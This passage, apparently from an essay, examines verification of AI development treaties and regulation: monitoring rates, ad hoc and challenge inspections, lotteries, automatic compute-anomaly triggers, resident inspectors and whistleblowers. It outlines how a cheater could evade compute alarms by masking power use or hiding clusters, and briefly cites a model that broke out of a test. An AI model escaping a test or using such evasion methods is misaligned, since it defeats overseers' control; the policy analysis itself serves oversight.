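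Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much monitoring an AI treaty would need. In his example, two rival countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI. Each gets 2.5 points if both comply, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 if it advances in secret without being caught. A country that is caught ends up in the open race, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of success.

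The amount of monitoring also has to grow during the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme by the one that is behind would take 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning, but only 5.7 months if it started after two years. By then, the countries would have to roughly double their monitoring to keep the same 32 percent chance of detecting the programme in time. In Gan's example, which has a 36-month pause, the burden of monitoring becomes too great for them after about 19 months. If the burden were half as large, they could still bear it at month 32, and a secret programme started after that would not have time to catch up before the pause ended. He chose the points for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but it is plausible that the need for monitoring would grow. A rate of inspection that deters cheating in the first year of an AI treaty may be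 too low in the third.

### Inspections that accuse nobody

In 1989, during the CWC negotiations, Britain proposed an "ad hoc inspection" to go alongside the challenge inspection. The proposal built on earlier West German papers and would have let any member send inspectors to a civil or military site in another member's territory without alleging a breach. The inspectors would have checked only whether anything there was banned or should have been declared. Asada, writing in Thakur and Haru, reports that developing countries rejected the proposal because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and they didn't want more visits to their factories. Part of the idea survives in the routine inspections of general chemical plants.

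South Africa returned to the problem in 2000. It expected members to make little use of challenge inspections and suggested a purely technical level of inspection between those and routine visits. A member, or the OPCW itself, could use it to say, in the delegate's words, "I am not sure what is going on here". A government puzzled by a plant's ventilation system could have it checked without claiming that the plant made nerve gas.

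Asada thinks the CWC might have avoided its present difficulty if it had included ad hoc inspections, and the frequent use of the International Atomic Energy Agency's complementary access gives his view some support. But even when the rules don't require an accusation, people can still infer one. If members made two ad hoc requests a year and both concerned Iran, everyone would take them as accusations. To avoid this, the British scheme would have needed dozens of requests a year, many of them to countries nobody suspected.

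It would also be hard to add such a scheme to the CWC now, because that would require a formal amendment. European states dropped the language of doubt from the Vienna Document in 1994, but that was a political text they revised regularly. Asada doubts that CWC members would take on more inspections without something in return. In 2007, Tucker suggested that Western countries pay for peaceful chemistry projects in developing countries that accepted more visits to general chemical plants. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have an easier task because they could include inspections without accusation from the start.

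### Friends first, or several accusers at once

Asada suggests that a member could request a challenge inspection of a friendly state to settle a technical question, such as whether a plant should have been declared. This would not require amending the CWC, which allows inspections to clarify "any questions concerning possible non-compliance". He thinks that wording is broad enough, though he admits that some would see the request as irregular. If other members followed the example, a practice like complementary access might develop under the existing text.

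The first inspection will set a precedent for later ones, and Tucker's 2002 proceedings warn that a badly run one could damage the treaty's credibility. It would be better to find out in a friendly country than in a hostile one that the inspectors' visas don't work. A friendly host could also set a generous standard of access that later hosts would find awkward to refuse.

But everyone would know that the two governments had arranged a friendly inspection, so Iran would learn very little from a British request to Germany about what an American request meant. Members have also held trial inspections for decades without anyone making a real request. A friendly inspection would help settle arguments about procedure, but it would probably do much less to remove the insult from a hostile one, unless friendly requests became so common that nobody paid attention to them.

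Several governments could instead request an inspection together. The accused state would find it harder to work out whose spy had supplied the evidence, and harder to punish all the governments than just one. In the earlier calculation, requesting an inspection of a Chinese site left Washington 0.2 points worse off, because it lost 3 points from a return inspection. If three governments made the request and China answered by inspecting only one of them, chosen at random, Washington's expected loss from retaliation would fall to 1 point, and it would gain 1.8 points overall.

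China could answer with three inspections, though, which would remove the advantage. Joint requests therefore work best under rules that limit the number of return inspections. They also take time to organise, and each extra government that sees the intelligence makes a leak more likely. If all the accusers belong to the same alliance, the accused will call the request a political campaign. One country from outside the alliance might add more credibility than five more allies, but it would be harder to recruit.

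### Quotas, lotteries and judges

An annual quota gives governments a reason to inspect even when they have no specific suspicion, since an unused inspection expires. The model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) supports this, because an operator facing inspectors who have committed to the right random plan will obey the rules as long as inspections remain. But after the last one, the operator has nothing to fear until the next year. European governments that rush to use their inspections in January therefore give up much of the deterrent value.

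A treaty could release the inspection allowance in stages, or require each side to keep one inspection until the last day of the year. It should also give every state its own allowance. If all members share a limit on how many inspections a country must accept, a friendly state can use up that limit with lenient inspections.

*Article X*, the draft AI treaty article on challenge inspections, caps them at 20 a year in any one party's territory. The cap protects the host but gives nobody a reason to inspect. It may also be too low. If a large country had 200 buildings that could hide a cluster of AI chips and inspectors chose among them at random, each building would have a 10 percent chance of being inspected in a given year. If an inspection of the right building found the cluster 40 percent of the time, a violator would have a 4 percent chance of being caught, and the penalty would have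 to be more than 25 times the gain to deter it. Good intelligence would improve the odds of choosing the right building, as it does for chemical weapons.

If the inspectorate can start inspections itself, no government has to make the accusation. But the nuclear inspectorate has also been reluctant to start them, partly because it depends on its hosts for access. A lottery could make this easier. Suppose an AI inspectorate carried out 20 inspections a year, 16 at randomly drawn sites and four because of tips, without revealing which were which. An inspected government would know only that there was a one-in-five chance that anybody suspected it. However, four-fifths of the inspections would go to sites that nobody was worried about. The inspectorate would also need the power to inspect a site solely because it was drawn, which *Article X* would not give it.

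Scher also mentions the possibility of an international judge, accepted in advance by the host country, who would approve search warrants. A judge wouldn't have to count votes or worry about losing access next year. But judges ask for evidence, so this would restore some of the burden that the CWC's drafters removed by setting no standard of proof. The host could also delay the judge's appointment.

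### Letting an alarm make the request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues go further and propose an AI treaty under which inspections would be triggered automatically. A global network would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that operators volunteered, and an anomaly in computing activity would set off an inspection. They argue that verification can't depend on a state's willingness to accuse, because states don't invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. Patronage is a doubtful explanation for the lack of a request over Syria, since Russia didn't have the votes to stop one. But an automatic trigger would also help with obstacles for which there is better evidence, because no government would have to name a target or answer for an inspection that found nothing.

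They leave open how to calibrate the triggers, which is the hardest part. Suppose the network watches 500 honest data centres and has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one in any given month. If every alarm led to an inspection, that would mean about five needless inspections a month, or 60 a year. If five other sites were cheating and each set off the alarm once a year, only 5 of 65 inspections, or 8 percent, would concern a real violation.

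One advantage is that an inspection is hardly an insult when 92 percent of alarms are false, and an honest data centre could expect one about every eight years. But sixty inspections, each with a team of 30 staying for 84 hours as in the Chamberlain scenario, would take 6,300 inspector-days. According to Tucker, that is more than twice the 2,651 the OPCW spent at ordinary chemical plants in the whole of 2005. An AI team might be much smaller, but governments paying for dozens of inspections that found nothing would soon ask for a less sensitive alarm. Lowering the error rate to 0.1 percent would cut the needless inspections to six a year, but would probably let more real violations through.

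A second check could remove most false alarms before inspectors travelled. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) takes this approach to finding nuclear warheads on satellites. If a first scan gives a false positive, another inspection platform approaches to about half a kilometre, or uses a higher dose of radiation, to resolve it. For a data centre, the second check might be a request for the site's job records. If it wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten, it would cut 60 inspections prompted by false alarms to six. The drawback is that both checks have to flag a violation for it to be caught. If each independently catches 80 percent of violations, together they catch 64 percent.

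Some honest sites would set off the alarm repeatedly, perhaps because their work was irregular. The satellite study found that 67 awkward targets, 0.8 percent of the total, took up 16 percent of the inspection effort, and recommends checking them by other means. An AI inspectorate could likewise station someone permanently at the few data centres that kept setting off alarms.

Operators would also study the alarm to find ways around it. If it responded to changes in electricity use, a cheater could keep the chips busy with pointless work before a banned training run, so that total use never changed. A hidden cluster would send no readings, and a smaller one can look like a hospital in grid data. A hostile state that falsified the data might even trigger an inspection of a rival's military site. A government can also refuse an automatic inspection, like any other. The alarm makes a request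 for inspection more likely, but other governments still have to impose the penalty for refusing.

### Cameras, residents and informants

Permanent monitoring doesn't depend on anyone requesting an inspection, so the chance of inspection is 100 percent. In the first example, with a gain of 10 and a 40 percent chance of detection, any penalty above 25 would then be enough. International inspectorates rely on permanent monitoring much more than states that inspect each other do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that the inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

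But a cheater will go where monitoring is weakest. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its least protected route. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared data centres and 5 percent at hidden ones, a careful cheater will use a hidden one and face a 5 percent chance of being caught, and the penalty needed rises to 200. Monitoring therefore reduces the number of challenge inspections a treaty needs, but makes the remaining ones more important. Monitoring also takes time to agree on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that the nuclear agency's model inspection agreement came 13 years after the agency was founded.

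Resident inspectors notice things that a camera would miss, and nobody has to justify their presence each day. The OPCW has used them at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Its *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) includes each rotation of these teams in its total of about 1,300 inspections by the end of 2002, so that figure overstates how often inspectors arrived somewhere new. Resident inspectors are also expensive. In 2005 they spent 15,519 inspector-days at 13 sites, or more than three people at each site every day of the year. Tucker wanted cameras and flow meters to take over part of the job and free inspectors for ordinary chemical plants.

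Resident inspectors at AI companies would be harder to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the nuclear agency at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A resident who hoped to work for the company later would have a reason to be friendly to it. Longer contracts, better pay and a ban on joining an inspected company would help, though the ban would also make recruitment harder.

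Whistleblowers can reveal hidden sites that cameras and residents miss, and a report is more likely when more people know the secret. If 50 people work on a banned project and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With five people it is 10 percent. A project that AI systems carried out with a handful of staff would therefore be much less likely to be exposed by an informant. Police states can also frighten people into silence, even if a treaty offers rewards and asylum.

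Scher lists two ways to get more information from insiders. Organisations could be required to submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that they are doing no banned research. Leaders could also order staff to report violations, as the director of the CIA did in 1973 when he told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Both measures make it harder to limit knowledge of a secret project to a few people. Whistleblowing makes challenge inspections more useful by giving accusers better evidence and helping inspectors decide where to look, but it doesn't replace them, because someone still has to enter the building to check a tip.

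### What carries over to companies

A domestic regulator doesn't need to start with a friendly request or a joint one, because companies can't inspect it in return. The rule that carries over best from treaties to AI developers is allowing audits without suspicion. The European Commission can already evaluate some models without suspecting a violation. Lawmakers could let it choose models at random, so that an evaluation wouldn't suggest the company had done something wrong. They could also set a minimum number of evaluations a year, which would protect the regulator from pressure to leave a national champion alone.

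There are so few leading developers that a regulator could audit all of them every year and use the lottery to decide the date and which systems to examine. This unpredictability matters for the American arrangement, in which companies hire their own auditors, because a company that knows when the auditor is coming and what the auditor will look at can fix or hide problems beforehand. The government could choose the auditor and the date while the company still pays for the audit.

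Penalties are also easier to apply to a company than to a government, which rarely faces such a predictable penalty for turning away international inspectors. A company can't hide a refusal, so the fine for it doesn't depend on the chance of inspection or detection. Under the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover, a company that takes in €20 billion a year would risk €600 million, and would have reason to refuse access only if it was hiding something worth more than that.

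Events that companies already have to notice could trigger evaluations automatically. A law might require an outside evaluation whenever a developer's model broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The regulator would have no discretion, so the company could not treat the evaluation as a hostile act. But the company might be tempted to hide the incident, so the penalty for doing so would have to be much larger than the cost of the evaluation.

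Resident inspectors have the longest domestic record. Scher notes that the American nuclear regulator has kept them at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. At an AI laboratory, they could watch a company's unreleased models, which the EU's powers may not reach. Financial rewards for whistleblowers also come from domestic law, and they should work better there than in a treaty because a court can order a company to pay and protect the employee who spoke up.
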